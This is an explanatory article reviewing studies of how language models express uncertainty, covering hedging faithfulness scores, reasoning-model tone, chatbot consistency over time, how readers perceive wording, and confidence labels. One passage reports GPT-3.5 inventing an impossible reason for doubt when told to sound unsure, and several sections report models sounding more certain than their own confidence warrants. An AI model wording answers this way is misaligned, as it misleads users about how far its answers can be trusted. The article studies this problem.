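A model is likely to hedge, or to state a percentage, where similar training text often did. Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, analyzed a popular training dataset and found that on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. Zhou suggests that models may be imitating this usage instead of reporting their own uncertainty.

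Post-training then changes the tone, partly because human raters often prefer confident answers. It can do this without changing what the model would answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from chat models, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and trained the models on the result. This taught the models to hedge more faithfully without changing the distribution of their answers. If training can add hedges without changing the answers, it can also remove them without changing the answers.

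Even an instruction in the prompt can set the tone of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain the same answer in several tones. Asked what two carts have in common right after they collide and stick together, the model had correctly chosen velocity. It gave a normal explanation when told to sound sure, but when told to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, writing that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. It still concluded that their velocities would be the same.

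### Hedges compared with internal uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a way to measure how well tone matches confidence. For each answer they calculate

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average covers all claims in the answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a claim on the basis of its wording alone, as estimated by another language model. Confidence is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. If a model flatly states "Sydney" (a decisiveness of 1) but only 40% of its other answers are compatible with that, the faithfulness is 0.4. A hedged "Sydney" with a decisiveness of 0.4 would score a perfect 1, although it is still the wrong city. The measure compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty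 and ignores the truth.

To compare models, the researchers average the scores so that every confidence level counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they did not hedge even when their answers varied considerably. When the prompt asked them to hedge if they were unsure, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about little-known subjects. On real search queries, no model scored above 0.59.

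These scores are even less impressive than they look. A model that gave every answer in the same half-sure tone, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75 even though its tone would convey no information. A model can therefore reach 0.70 by hedging more often, even if it doesn't hedge in the right places. In the two well-performing cases that Yona and colleagues plotted, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, so there has been little progress by this measure.

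Part of the mismatch could be a difference in vocabulary. A model might use "perhaps" when it is 90% confident, which would mislead people but would still inform anyone who knew the model's habits. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each model and set, they calculated the average confidence behind each hedge, again using repeated answers. They then checked how far these averages were from the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions.

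| Model | Average error, same set of questions | Average error, other sets | Spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A dictionary that translated GPT-5's hedges into confidence levels would be off by 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 points on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more consistent, but its hedges all express nearly the same confidence. The last column is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so if the average confidence behind Gemini's hedges were 80%, they would typically differ from that average by only about 6 points.

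Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for every model. The presence of a hedge is therefore probably more informative to a reader than the choice between "possibly" and "probably". Even this may not hold for ordinary chats, because the models in these tests were instructed to hedge when uncertain.

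### The tone of reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "maybe" and "wait" in their chains of thought, but a chain can sound about as decisive on questions the model usually gets wrong as on those it usually gets right. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the decisiveness of each step in the chains of seven models. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 on legal questions, of which it got 76% right, and 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, of which it got 6% right. QwQ-32B's average varied somewhat more, from 0.75 on a mathematics contest (87% right) to 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam (11% right).

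Models with reasoning training did not automatically hedge more faithfully than models without it. Prompts adapted from *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how to improve hedging in ordinary chat models, also mostly failed to help reasoning models.

Some of the mismatch may come from how researchers measure confidence, since a tone that seems too hesitant by one estimate can seem about right by another. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence in three ways, which gave different averages for QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam: 0.82 from the network's internal state together with its token probabilities, 0.61 from token probabilities alone, and 0.70 from rewriting each step ten times and checking whether the new versions agreed.

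### Does temperature change hedging?

No published study appears to have measured how temperature affects the amount of hedging in a chatbot's answers. Ivgi and colleagues tested different temperatures, but they counted correct, false and repeated items, not hedges. Eikema and colleagues report that their training method works with different decoding strategies, but this result concerns models trained to hedge.

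The softmax formula suggests that raising the temperature could make hedging more or less common, depending on whether a hedge or a plain statement is the more probable opening. Suppose an answer begins with a hedge 5% of the time at T = 1, and with a plain statement otherwise. The hedge would then appear in 0.3% of answers at T = 0.5 and in 19% at T = 2. If the hedge instead appeared 95% of the time at T = 1, raising the temperature to 2 would reduce that to 81%. Real answers have many more possible openings and more places for a hedge, so only an experiment could show the size of the effect.

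### Different answers on different days

A single assured answer doesn't show a user whether the chatbot would give the same one tomorrow. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

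Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact found a handful of clear consistency failures, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several also stated rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, without the caveats needed for accuracy. In its title, the charity calls this "a confidence problem".

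An update or a new web search can change a chatbot's answer from one day to the next, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that the model was unsure. Repeating a question a few times also may not reveal that the answers vary. If a chatbot is wrong at random on one day in ten, someone who asks on three different days has only a 27% chance of seeing both the right and the wrong answer.

### What readers make of wording and length

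*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that measurements of tone matter only if people perceive it in much the same way. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that wording strongly affects readers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

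With the models' normal explanations, participants were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about their likely errors that was missing from the wording of their answers. They got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, because they are old models and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The same level of trust would be less misplaced on everyday questions that current chatbots usually get right.

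In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone and length of the explanations. Participants trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and its certainty. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. In reasoning models, by contrast, a longer chain of thought is a weak sign of a wrong answer.

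Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose tone matches its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when an unsure explanation accompanied low model confidence. Participants' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. No participant used such a chatbot, but the result suggests that hedges would be useful if models put them in the right places.

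### Speed and reputation as signs of confidence

People also infer confidence from things other than words. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the agent chose faster.

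Participants believed the agent was another person half the time and a robot the other half. The same rules generated the choices and response times of both, but the robot received an average rating of 54 and the person 46. The difference also appeared when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, but it was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

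Another experiment tested whether beliefs about ability cause the difference. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better earlier record as more confident.

The agents made quick choices and wrote no prose, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots. If they do, a chatbot with a good reputation will seem sure of an answer however it words it. Its speed would be an unreliable sign of confidence, because speed depends on model size and server load as well as on how much reasoning a question requires.

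Trust can also affect how carefully people check an answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who relied on a chatbot's advice became more confident in the chatbot and in themselves. They wrote more detailed responses but missed key information because they had not checked the output thoroughly.

### Labels that show confidence

A developer could display the model's confidence next to the answer instead of leaving readers to infer it from the tone. Warren, Eser and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta tested this idea in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

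In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for more information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave.

Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw no indicator, while others saw source icons, a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

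Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount, 3.77 compared with 3.62. The wrong answers contained obvious errors. One multiplied force by mass to get an acceleration, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when it was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. The level of confidence still affected how much trust changed. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 points after a low-confidence one, perhaps partly because it had started higher in the high-confidence case.

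Warren and colleagues paired indicators of high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the indicators contained no information about correctness. The experiment therefore shows how people react to indicators, but not whether accurate ones would help them find errors.

The interviewees also disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", and several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" is likely to check less than someone who expects about three such answers in 20 to be wrong.
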